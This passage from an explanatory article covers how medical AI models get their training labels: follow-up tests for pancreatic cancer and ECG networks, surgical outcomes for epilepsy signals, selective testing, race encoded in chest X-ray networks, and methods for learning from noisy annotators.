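For PANDA, the second test can be a contrast scan, an MRI or an endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe through the mouth to image the pancreas up close. In a Dutch study of 139 high-risk patients, cited in *Prospective clinical validation of a novel artificial intelligence system for real-time detection*, only endoscopic ultrasound found small solid tumors or their precursors. Cao and colleagues estimate that ten follow-up exams, enough to find about one cancer at their forecast rate, would cost between $1,264 and $1,685 in Shanghai. Ajit Goenka, REDMOD's senior author, told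 the New York Times that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have been seriously frightened and had unnecessary tests.

In a simulated screening program described by 申, sending only people flagged by the esophagus model to endoscopy reduced the number of endoscopies per malignant lesion found from 59 to 19.

A second test is harder to find for REDMOD. If a tumor is too small to show on the first scan, a contrast scan or ultrasound may miss it too, so a normal result would not prove that the flag was wrong. GI & Hepatology News reports that doctors have no agreed procedure for these cases. They could repeat the scans over time or use a different kind of evidence. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* quotes an outside researcher who is developing a urine test and would like to combine it with a tool like REDMOD.

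### Whether finding it earlier helps

Patients whose cancer is found early live longer after diagnosis, but this alone doesn't prove that screening saved them. Imagine a woman who will die of pancreatic cancer in December 2030 whatever her doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis in June 2030, she is dead a year later. If a scan reveals the cancer in June 2028, she counts as a one-year survivor, but she dies on the same day. This is called *lead-time bias*. Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumors, because they stay detectable for longer before they cause symptoms.

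Both effects could inflate the best results so far. 夏 reports that in a trial in Shanghai, 90% of patients in the screening group survived for one year, compared with 49% in the control group. Cao and colleagues cite a median survival of 9.8 years for high-risk people whose cancer was found by screening, and 1.5 years for those diagnosed outside such programs. Early surgery very probably accounts for some of these large differences, but survival measured from diagnosis can't show how much.

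More convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned people to have their scans analyzed or not, then counted deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone in each group from the day of assignment. Earlier diagnosis would lower that count only if treatment postponed or prevented some deaths. The number of advanced cancers per 100,000 people could give an earlier indication. The percentage of cancers found early would be a poor substitute because it rises whenever screening finds additional slow-growing tumors, even if just as many people develop advanced disease.

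*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, concludes that no imaging study has yet shown that AI leads to earlier-stage diagnoses, more operations or longer survival. Current trials may not show whether it does. One registered study of PANDA, listed by Syfrah, follows a group of people without random assignment and mainly measures how many cancers it detects and how often its flags are right. The Mayo Clinic team is preparing a prospective study of REDMOD called AI-PACED.

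A trial that counts deaths would have to be very large. At 13 cases per 100,000 adults, even a group of 100,000 people would include only about 13 existing cancers at the first scan. Enrolling high-risk patients would make such a trial more practical, but its result might not apply to people who have a routine chest scan.

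## Heart and brain recordings labeled by later tests

A cancer label can take years to arrive, but labels for heart patients often arrive within days, because doctors who order a quick recording of the heartbeat may follow it with an ultrasound or an X-ray of the arteries. Developers can then train a network to predict the later result from the earlier recording.

The quick recording is an electrocardiogram (ECG). Electrodes on the skin pick up the voltages that drive each heartbeat. The machine usually records for 10 seconds and draws 12 curves, called leads, which show the same beats from different directions. In each beat, a small bump appears when the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike when the lower chambers activate, and a broader wave when the lower chambers recover. A cardiologist checks the rhythm, measures the intervals and looks for shapes that usually go with disease.

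Cardiologists can see the whole ECG trace. Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*, argue that human readers are limited by the rules they know, and that a neural network may find patterns outside those rules. They add that some conditions don't show in an ECG at all, so no network can detect them from one.

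### Weak pumping, labeled by ultrasound

The *ejection fraction* is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pumps out. A low value can go unnoticed for years, although early treatment helps. Doctors measure it with ultrasound, which most general clinics don't have.

In 2019, Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on ECGs from 44,959 patients, labeled by whether an ultrasound had found an ejection fraction of 35% or less. On 52,870 other patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7% (HealthDay, 2019). Siontis and colleagues give the sensitivity as 93.0%, which looks like the AUC copied by mistake. About 8% of the test patients had a low ejection fraction (Mayo Clinic, 2019), so roughly one in three of the patients the network flagged had one.

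Some of the wrong flags may have been early warnings. Among patients with no weakness on the ultrasound, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop it over the next few years. Siontis and colleagues suggest the ECG changes before the pumping weakens. The network may also have detected a risk factor, such as the thickened heart muscle that often comes with high blood pressure.

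A randomized trial then tested whether doctors could use the flags. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), 120 primary care teams either received the network's results or worked as usual, and 22,641 of their patients had an ECG. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients with the network's help and 1.6% without it. In a later trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, the rates were 1.5% with AI help and 1.1% without it, and the two groups had almost the same number of ultrasounds.

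The main outcome of both trials was a new diagnosis, so they don't settle whether patients lived longer. The accuracy seems to carry over to other hospitals. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that a device of this kind remained accurate in four US health systems.

### A rhythm disorder between episodes

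In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly, which can lead to a stroke. The disorder often comes and goes, so a cardiologist who reads an ECG recorded during a normal spell has no abnormal rhythm to mark.

The Mayo team therefore labeled normal traces using the same patient's other ECGs, counting a patient as positive if an ECG within the next 31 days showed atrial fibrillation. The team trained the network on data from 126,526 patients. *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of Machine Learning* reports that 3,051 patients (8.4%) in the test data had verified atrial fibrillation, and that the network reached a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%. At those rates, about one in four of the patients it flagged had verified atrial fibrillation.

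The other three were probably not all false alarms, because patients counted as negative if no ECG had caught the disorder, as AJMC's *AI can help ECG detect atrial fibrillation, Mayo Clinic study says* notes. A follow-up study avoided this problem by giving about 1,000 patients at risk of stroke a monitor to wear for up to 30 days. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 patients whom the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 rated low-risk (1.6%).

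The choice of normal traces also affects accuracy. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, found higher accuracy when the data included traces taken after the first recorded episode. Those traces may show effects of the episode or its treatment. A network that relies on these effects would be less useful for people not yet diagnosed.

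### Blocked arteries that the rule misses

In an emergency, doctors look at the ST segment, the stretch of the ECG between the spike and the recovery wave. If it is raised in a patient with heart attack symptoms, they send the patient straight to a catheterization laboratory. A cardiologist there passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries, injects dye, takes an X-ray called an angiogram and opens the blockage. Patients without the rise usually wait for blood tests.

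The rule misses many people who need the procedure immediately. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 24% to 35% of heart attack patients without the rise have a completely blocked artery. The blood tests can't identify these patients until it is too late to save the heart muscle. Training a network on cardiologists' readings would not help much, because those readings follow the rule.

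Al-Zaiti and colleagues took their labels from angiograms and hospital records instead. They collected the ambulance ECGs of 7,313 patients with chest pain or similar symptoms, excluding those already identified by ambulance crews or their machines using the ST rule. Two reviewers, who did not see the ECG analyses, decided whether each patient had an artery with little or no blood flow. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.771, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The model combined 73 measurements from each ECG, such as the width and tilt of the recovery wave. The researchers trained it on patients in Pittsburgh and ran the final test on 3,287 patients in North Carolina.

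The model's AUC there was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for clinicians who read the ECGs and 0.75 for commercial software. The study also reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98%, but these come from two different cutoffs. Converted into patients, the results are roughly these:

| | Blocked arteries found, out of 209 | False alarms among the other 3,078 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 121 | 215 |
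| Commercial software | 165 | 616 |
| Model, strict cutoff | 91 | 77 |
| Model, lenient cutoff | 181 | 838 |

Neither cutoff beats the clinicians on both measures. But the higher AUC suggests that the model ranks patients better, and a hospital could use the strict cutoff to decide who goes to the laboratory and the lenient one to decide who can safely wait. Even the lenient cutoff missed 28 patients, but 24 of them had no diagnostic change on their ECG, so much of the remaining error may come from the ECG rather than the model.

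The best-known system of this kind is Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the company Powerful Medical that analyzes the whole ECG. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review, reports a test on 2,222 patients in which the network detected 80.6% of blocked arteries. ECG specialists detected 73.0% and the ST rule 32.5%, both with slightly fewer false alarms than the network.

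Its sensitivity has been lower elsewhere. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* reports that, among 24,511 patients with chest pain in Swedish emergency departments, it found 52% of the blocked arteries, while the ST rule found 23%. The study excluded patients whom ambulances had taken directly to a heart unit, who probably included many of the obvious cases. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), a Portuguese study, reports a sensitivity of 58.9%. Andrade and colleagues describe this as comparable to that of experienced cardiologists and call for local calibration before hospitals adopt the model widely.

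In a study of 1,032 US patients for whom doctors had already called in the catheterization team, Queen of Hearts would have cut false activations from 41.8% to 7.9% and raised sensitivity from 71% to 92%. ACC's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) describes the study as one of the first large real-world evaluations. But according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, these gains are modeled, because the researchers ran the software on old recordings and no doctor acted on its output. The sample also leaves out patients whose heart attacks doctors had not suspected, who are the main concern in the argument against the ST rule.

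The rule misses blocked arteries, but a skeptic could still doubt that software should replace it. Catheterization can injure an artery or the kidneys. Patients who wait longer for it die more often, but they may also differ from other patients in other ways. The angiogram comes after the ECG, and an artery can close or reopen in between, so the label may not match the state of the heart during the ECG. A normal result from the software also offers limited reassurance. Powerful Medical's *AI enhanced electrocardiogram for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (2026) reports that in high-risk patients without the ST rise, a single early ECG was not enough to rule out a blockage, and that repeated ECGs improved detection.

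Randomized trials are testing whether patients benefit. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes DIFOCCULT-3, which is enrolling 6,000 patients at 18 sites in Turkey to test treatment guided by Queen of Hearts. The trial measures deaths and returns to hospital over one year, and results are expected in 2026. Another trial, listed by Syfrah, enrolls only patients who don't meet the ST rule and measures how soon they get treatment and how much heart muscle they lose.

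### Fast signals from inside the skull

More than a third of people with epilepsy don't respond to medication, and some of them have surgery to remove the tissue that starts their seizures. The operation stops the seizures in 50% to 85% of cases, according to *Self-Supervised Data-Driven Approach Defines Pathological High-Frequency Oscillations in Human*. To find that tissue, doctors may place electrodes inside the skull and look for *high-frequency oscillations*, short bursts of 80 to 500 cycles a second that stand out from the background. Some of these bursts come from diseased tissue, but others are part of healthy activity such as storing memories, as *Identification of Epileptogenic and Non-epileptogenic High-Frequency Oscillations* explains.

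Experts can't reliably label the high-frequency oscillations that cause seizures because they have no agreed definition of them. *Refining epileptogenic high-frequency oscillations using deep learning* describes agreement between readers as poor even on whether an oscillation is present. That study first trained a network to copy expert labels for 12,958 events from 19 children. The network separated real oscillations from artifacts with 96.3% accuracy, but copying these labels could not teach it which real oscillations cause seizures.

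For that, the researchers used the results of surgery. They took 84,602 bursts from nine patients whose seizures stopped after an operation, and labeled a burst "harmful" if it came from the part of the brain that was removed. Since the operations worked, the surgeons must have removed the tissue responsible, so bursts from the removed part are more likely to be harmful than bursts from the part left behind. These labels are crude, because the removed part also produced healthy bursts. But if healthy bursts are equally common in both parts, and harmful ones occur only in the removed part, then about half of the healthy bursts are labeled "harmful", compared with all of the harmful ones, and a network can learn to tell the two apart.

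The method fails if one kind of healthy burst comes mainly from tissue that surgeons tend to remove. The hippocampus, which helps to form memories, produces healthy bursts, and surgeons sometimes remove part of it. A network trained on such patients could learn to classify those bursts as harmful, and the patients' recovery would appear to confirm it. Failed operations can't correct the error, because they don't show which of the remaining bursts were harmful.

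Two small studies suggest that the bursts mark relevant tissue. *Resection of high frequency oscillations predicts seizure outcome in the individual patient* (Fedele, Burnos and colleagues, 2017) used software to find the area with the most bursts in each of 20 patients. Surgeons had removed this area completely in 16 patients, 13 of whom became free of seizures. Seizures returned in the four patients who kept part of it. In *Detecting high‐frequency oscillations in real time during epilepsy surgery with neuromorphic hardware*, bursts remained after surgery in 10 of 54 patients, and nine of those 10 had a poor outcome.

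### Patients whom nobody tested

An angiogram can label an ECG only if a doctor ordered the angiogram. Al-Zaiti and colleagues searched hospital records from the 30 days after each patient's call, but their definition of a blocked artery required an angiogram. A patient who had a blockage but never got an angiogram would therefore count as healthy. Such selective labels can distort a model in opposite directions.

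In a hypothetical example, 1,000 emergency patients with chest pain look identical in the hospital's records, and 100 of them have a blocked artery. The doctors can see who is pale and sweating, which the records omit. They test 200 patients, mostly the pale ones, and find 65 blockages. Another 1,000 patients have nausea but no chest pain. Again 100 have a blockage, but the doctors rarely suspect one. They test 20 of these patients more or less at random and find two blockages.

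| Group | True risk | Risk according to tested patients only | Risk if untested patients count as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 10% | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| Nausea | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |

A model trained only on tested patients overstates the risk in the first group, because the doctors chose the sick patients for testing. Counting untested patients as healthy does moderate harm in that group and severe harm in the second, where the model learns that nausea is safe. Although the labels come from angiograms, they reproduce the doctors' failure to recognize who needed testing. The hospital can't tell the two groups apart from its records, which omit the doctors' reasons for testing.

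In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem with data from 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. Doctors had tested for a blockage in 2.9% of the visits. A model trained on the test results predicted blockages from 16,405 facts known when a patient arrived. In the data held out for evaluation, doctors had found 266 blockages, and the model's predictions implied that testing the untested patients it rated high-risk would find another 2,738. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECGs, which the doctors had seen but the model had not been given, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

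They therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors by what later happened to those patients. Among the riskiest 0.15% of untested patients, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days. Common guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%.

This remedy assumes that missed blockages caused the events and that doctors had not knowingly spared frail patients a risky procedure. To check the second assumption, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. The event rate among these patients was still 4.3%. The hospital's records would leave out anyone who survived and was treated elsewhere, so the true rates may be higher.

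Their other remedy compares shifts whose staff test patients at different rates. The hour of arrival largely determines which team a patient sees. If the shifts receive similar patients, differences in patients' later health should come from the testing. On average, more testing made no detectable difference. Among the patients with the highest predicted risk, however, arriving on one of the shifts that tested most lowered the death rate over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

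This comparison is valid only if high-testing shifts differ from low-testing ones in nothing else that affects survival. The effect is large enough to raise some doubt about this. In one example from the study, the share of high-risk patients tested rose from 16.8% on the shifts that tested least to 19.9% on those that tested most. If those extra tests alone explained the result, about four in five of them would have to prevent a death. Another estimate in the study has a much wider gap between shifts, which would make the effect more believable, but attentive teams may also give better care in other ways. The method provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test.

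The trial of the network for weak pumping used random assignment, which removes the worry about differences between teams. It was not designed to study selective labels, but its results allow a similar comparison. Among flagged patients in the usual-care group, 38.1% had an ultrasound and 14.5% received a new diagnosis. In the group whose doctors saw the flags, the figures were 49.6% and 19.5%. That is 115 more ultrasounds and 50 more diagnoses per 1,000 flagged patients. The difference works out to 43 extra diagnoses per 100 extra scans, compared with 38 diagnoses per 100 scans under usual care.

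The extra scans were thus at least as productive as those doctors would have ordered anyway, although the trial was too small to measure this precisely. A doctor's earlier decision not to scan a flagged patient was poor evidence of a healthy heart, and using such decisions as negative labels would have trained a model on many wrong answers. Even when doctors could see the flags, they left about half of these patients without an ultrasound.

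## Race predicted from X-rays that show no visible sign of it

Developers trained the heart networks to find conditions doctors wanted to know about, but a network can also pick up information nobody asked for. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that predict a patient's race from X-rays with high accuracy, although radiologists generally assume that X-rays do not reveal race.

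"Race" here means patients' self-reported race, which Gichoya and colleagues treat as a social category, not a biological one. Their nine datasets included about 680,000 chest X-rays from three US collections, plus chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other collections. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.90 on other collections), about 0.9 for X-rays of hands and necks, and 0.81 for mammograms.

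The study based its claim that physicians can't do this on the common view among radiologists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists, each with over 10 years of experience in chest imaging, judged patients' sex, age group and race from 480 chest X-rays. They did fairly well on sex but barely better than guessing on race. Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero, a general model that had learned from X-rays and their written reports. A simple classifier trained on its internal representation identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The classifier had learned from examples with known race, while the radiologists had no practice, so the test doesn't show that people could never learn the task.

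### Looking for the source

Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations.

| Test | AUC for race | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from body mass index alone | 0.55 | Body mass index as the main clue |
| Predict from disease labels alone | 0.57 to 0.61 | The listed diseases as the main clue |
| Predict from age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | These recorded facts as a sufficient explanation |
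| Use only X-rays labeled as having no finding | 0.94 | A need for labeled disease in the image |
| Clip the brightest pixels, which include bone | 0.94 to 0.96 | The brightness of dense bone as a necessary clue |
| Predict from average brightness | 0.50 | Overall brightness as a clue |

The first three tests are weaker than they look, because an image shows a body in far more detail than a single number or a list of diseases. The networks also worked among patients of similar body mass index, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, which is more convincing. Disease may still play some part. A network trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUC of only 0.75, although a smaller training set could also explain this. The researchers also could not check whether clipping had removed all traces of bone.

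They then divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less accurately. So no single region is necessary, but a network may still use a region whose information also appears elsewhere.

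The last group of tests separated coarse shading from fine detail. Given only the coarse shading, the networks stayed accurate until the image was badly blurred. They also stayed accurate when given only the fine detail, even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The networks therefore did not need recognizable anatomy to predict race.

Later studies traced part of the signal to how hospitals take and process images. Average brightness had not helped predict race, but Burns, Zaiman and colleagues could predict it from counts of how many pixels had each shade of gray (*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, 2023). Sutariya and Petersen (*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, 2026) cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found a major contribution from technical settings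 such as the view, the direction in which X-rays pass through the chest. They pass either from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often from a portable machine at the bedside. If one racial group more often has bedside X-rays, the view is a clue to race. Lotter's result weakens an argument by Gichoya and colleagues, who had presumed that the imaging process did not depend on race in two of their collections.

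Race is harder to predict from some kinds of images than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds but predicted race less accurately. The race predictions did not carry over well to another institution, and they seemed to depend on other known differences between racial groups.

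### What a reviewer would miss

The concern is that a network trained to detect disease also detects the patient's race, and that this influences its diagnosis.

Suppose a network scores X-rays for fluid around the lungs and flags scores of 50 or more. Patients with fluid have scores spread evenly from 40 to 80, so the network misses 25% of them. If it also takes 4 points off every Black patient's score, it misses 35% of the Black patients with fluid. A radiologist who sees the fluid can correct a miss but can't tell the extra misses from the others, because nothing visible in the image shows that the score should have been 4 points higher. The radiologist will also approve correct answers that depend partly on race.

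In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that networks more often classified sick patients as healthy if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes. In the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, CheXzero matched or exceeded radiologists' accuracy on three conditions, but its rate of missed findings differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The cause of such gaps is disputed. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which racial disparities tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and disease.

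### Probing for race inside the network

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and its last layer calculates the diagnosis from them. In a *probe*, researchers freeze the network and train a simple model to predict race from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network *encodes* race. Researchers can run this test without knowing which features of the image reveal race.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, probed many networks trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in deciding whether an X-ray showed any finding. These correlations don't establish that the encoding causes the gaps.

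Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, argue that a network may encode a trait without using it. In six general models, they subtracted the average difference between the internal numbers for Black and white patients, then retrained the last layer. The probe had detected race with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. Removing signs of heart failure, which was harder to detect, lowered it by 0.018. In a test with four racial groups, removing race reduced the gap in diagnostic AUC between them only from 0.071 to 0.070.

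This is good evidence that race adds little to a model's overall ranking of patients, but weaker evidence about missed diagnoses. With the same last layer, the subtraction would shift all scores in a group by the same amount. As with the knee network, such a shift changes neither the ranking within the group nor the group's AUC. In the fluid example, adding the 4 points back to Black patients' scores would reduce the share of missed cases among them from 35% to 25% without changing their AUC. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible probe could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91.

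Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured error rates instead, before and after erasing the information about age, sex and race that a linear probe can read from two general models. Before the erasure, classifiers built on the models called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points for the first model and 13.6 for the second. Afterwards the gaps were 5.4 and 10.1 points. The gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points for the first model and from 10.6 to 9.6 for the second, though the first model's result was too uncertain to establish a change. The first model's classifier missed sick patients over 80 slightly less often than those in the largest age group before the erasure, and slightly more often afterwards.

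So the encoded information does seem to affect which patients these classifiers miss, at least for age. For race the question remains open.

### Counting errors by group

An auditor can also compare a network's errors across groups without looking inside it. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine general models. They used data from Boston and Stanford, the two hospitals in the study that had recorded race.

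Within each hospital, no classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford had significant racial differences in false alarm rates. In Boston, the typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, it was 6.

Fewer false alarms often came with more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the classifiers typically raised 13 false alarms per 100 X-rays that lacked the finding when the patients were Hispanic, compared with 28 when they were white. But they also detected only 50% of findings in the Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in the white patients. A shift in scores like the one in the fluid example would produce this pattern.

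Such a shift doesn't prove that a classifier uses race, since the groups may also differ in how sick they are or how the hospital takes their X-rays. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the general model with an untrained network and trained only the last layer, the differences in false alarms were about as large, so pretraining was probably not the cause. The results also don't prove that the AUCs were equal. In Boston they typically differed by 0.060, but a difference had to be about 0.082 to be statistically significant.

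If the problem is a shift, a hospital may be able to reduce it by changing the score at which the software flags an image. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this, but they cite Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. This method works without giving the software patients' race.

These audits can also mislead. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the two hospitals' data, 40 of the 117 classifiers appeared to have a racial difference in AUC that neither hospital showed by itself. After the researchers shuffled race at random among patients, 52% of tests still found a significant difference in false alarms when they treated several X-rays of one patient as independent evidence, compared with 5% when they resampled whole patients.

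### Changing the input

Another check is to change only the trait and see whether the answer changes. This is easy with text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) rewrote the medical histories in 330 published cases, giving each patient eight combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The check is harder with an X-ray because there is no word to replace and nobody knows which pixels to edit.

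Researchers can still remove parts of the image that the diagnosis shouldn't need. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease in X-rays that were either cropped to a box around the lungs or blacked out everywhere except the lungs and a margin around them. They then probed the networks for information about race.

| Version of the X-ray | AUC for race, second hospital | AUC for diagnosis, second hospital |
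|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Surroundings blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping removed a little of the racial information at the second hospital, with almost no loss of accuracy, but at the hospital that supplied the training data, the probe predicted race equally well with and without cropping. Even with whole images, these AUCs for race are far below the roughly 0.97 that networks reach when researchers train them to predict race, so the disease networks apparently kept only part of the signal available in the image.

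### Corrected models at new hospitals

All these checks require someone to suspect a particular trait. Testing a model at a new hospital can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of, provided the shortcut doesn't work there. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to recognize where an X-ray came from. Such a model can look accurate if one hospital in the data has more sick patients than the others.

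In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tried to correct networks before moving them to other hospitals. Some methods gave more weight to groups with poor results. Others trained the network so that a second network could not recover the trait from its internal numbers. At the original hospital, several methods reduced the gaps between groups in missed diagnoses with little loss in AUC, although the predicted probabilities sometimes became less reliable.

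The corrections often did not carry over to outside data. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and trait that the researchers examined, networks with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three others the two were only weakly related. One uncorrected network trained at Stanford called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

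A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and trait. On average, picking the network that encoded the least information about the trait led to smaller gaps on the outside datasets than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This supports using probes to choose a network, even though a probe can't show that a network uses the information it encodes.

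An average result doesn't guarantee that a chosen network will be fair at a particular hospital. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024), Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. Hospitals would still need to know their patients' race to count errors by race, and only two of the six chest X-ray collections in the study recorded it.

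## Learning from weak annotators and weak models

A hospital needs correct answers to count a network's errors. Sometimes nobody has them, and a project must rely on several people or programs that each make frequent mistakes. Each of these is a *weak supervisor*, a labeler that is less accurate than the system being trained could become.

### Error rates from disagreements

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records when the patients' true conditions are unknown. The method works because accurate observers agree more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as their mistakes are unrelated.

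Take yes-or-no questions, and let p be the probability that a labeler is right, whatever the true answer. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = ½ + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three labelers give three agreement rates for three unknowns. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of the cases and with Carl on 66%, while Ben and Carl agree on 58%. The products of their (2p − 1) terms are then 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. For Ana,

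(2p − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64,

so if she does better than chance, she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and for Carl. A majority vote of the three would be right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone. If she says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 9 to about 5.4 in favor of yes, assuming that both answers are equally common.

The full method gives each labeler *m* a table A_m(j, k), the probability of answering *j* when the truth is *k*. If d(k) is the share of cases in class *k*, the probability that a case belongs to *k* is proportional to

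d(k) × A₁(answer₁, k) × A₂(answer₂, k) × …

The software starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates the tables from that guess, uses the formula to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A poor starting guess can lead to a poor solution.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), compares this method with majority voting on three datasets labeled by online workers. It reduced the share of wrong labels from 34.9% to 30.0% in the first dataset, from 21.3% to 12.0% in the second and from 10.3% to 7.3% in the third.

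### Labelers with the same blind spot

The formula multiplies the probabilities because it assumes that the labelers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. That assumption fails when the labelers see the same view.

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the sensor record shows disease in 100, and 40 of those look normal to every labeler. Each of three labelers also makes random mistakes on 10% of all scans. Any two of them agree on 82% of the scans, so the calculation yields an accuracy of 90% for each labeler and a total of about 60 diseased scans. But each labeler finds only 58 of the 100 diseased scans. Any two labelers miss about 33 of the same ones, compared with 18 if their misses were unrelated.

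Nobody could detect this from the labels, because a collection with 60 diseased scans and no hidden ones would produce the same pattern of answers, however many scans and labelers the project added. The method has estimated how well people report what they can see.

Some methods look for dependence by grouping labelers whose answers are correlated. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a version that treats each group's shared opinion as a single noisy answer, and it beat the ordinary methods in a simulation with four groups. This helps when the groups have different views, but if all the labelers belong to one group, there is no other opinion to compare theirs with.

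Even adding a labeler with a different view can backfire if the analysis assumes that all labelers err independently. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients who each took five tests for an infection. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same patients. The fifth, a culture, worked differently and had a specificity of 99%. When the analysis treated all five tests as independent, it underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 8.3% of the datasets. Presumably, when the culture found an infection that all four blood tests had missed, the analysis tended to count it as a false alarm.

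When an analysis allowed for the blood tests missing the same cases, its interval contained the true value 96.9% of the time, but Keddie and colleagues had specified which tests might be related. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this in advance, ideally from knowledge of how the tests work.

### Correcting the training loss

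If the developers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct for it during training. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a positive case gets a negative label, and ρ₋ the probability that a negative case gets a positive one. The loss ℓ(t, y) is the penalty for predicting *t* when the label is *y*. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace it with

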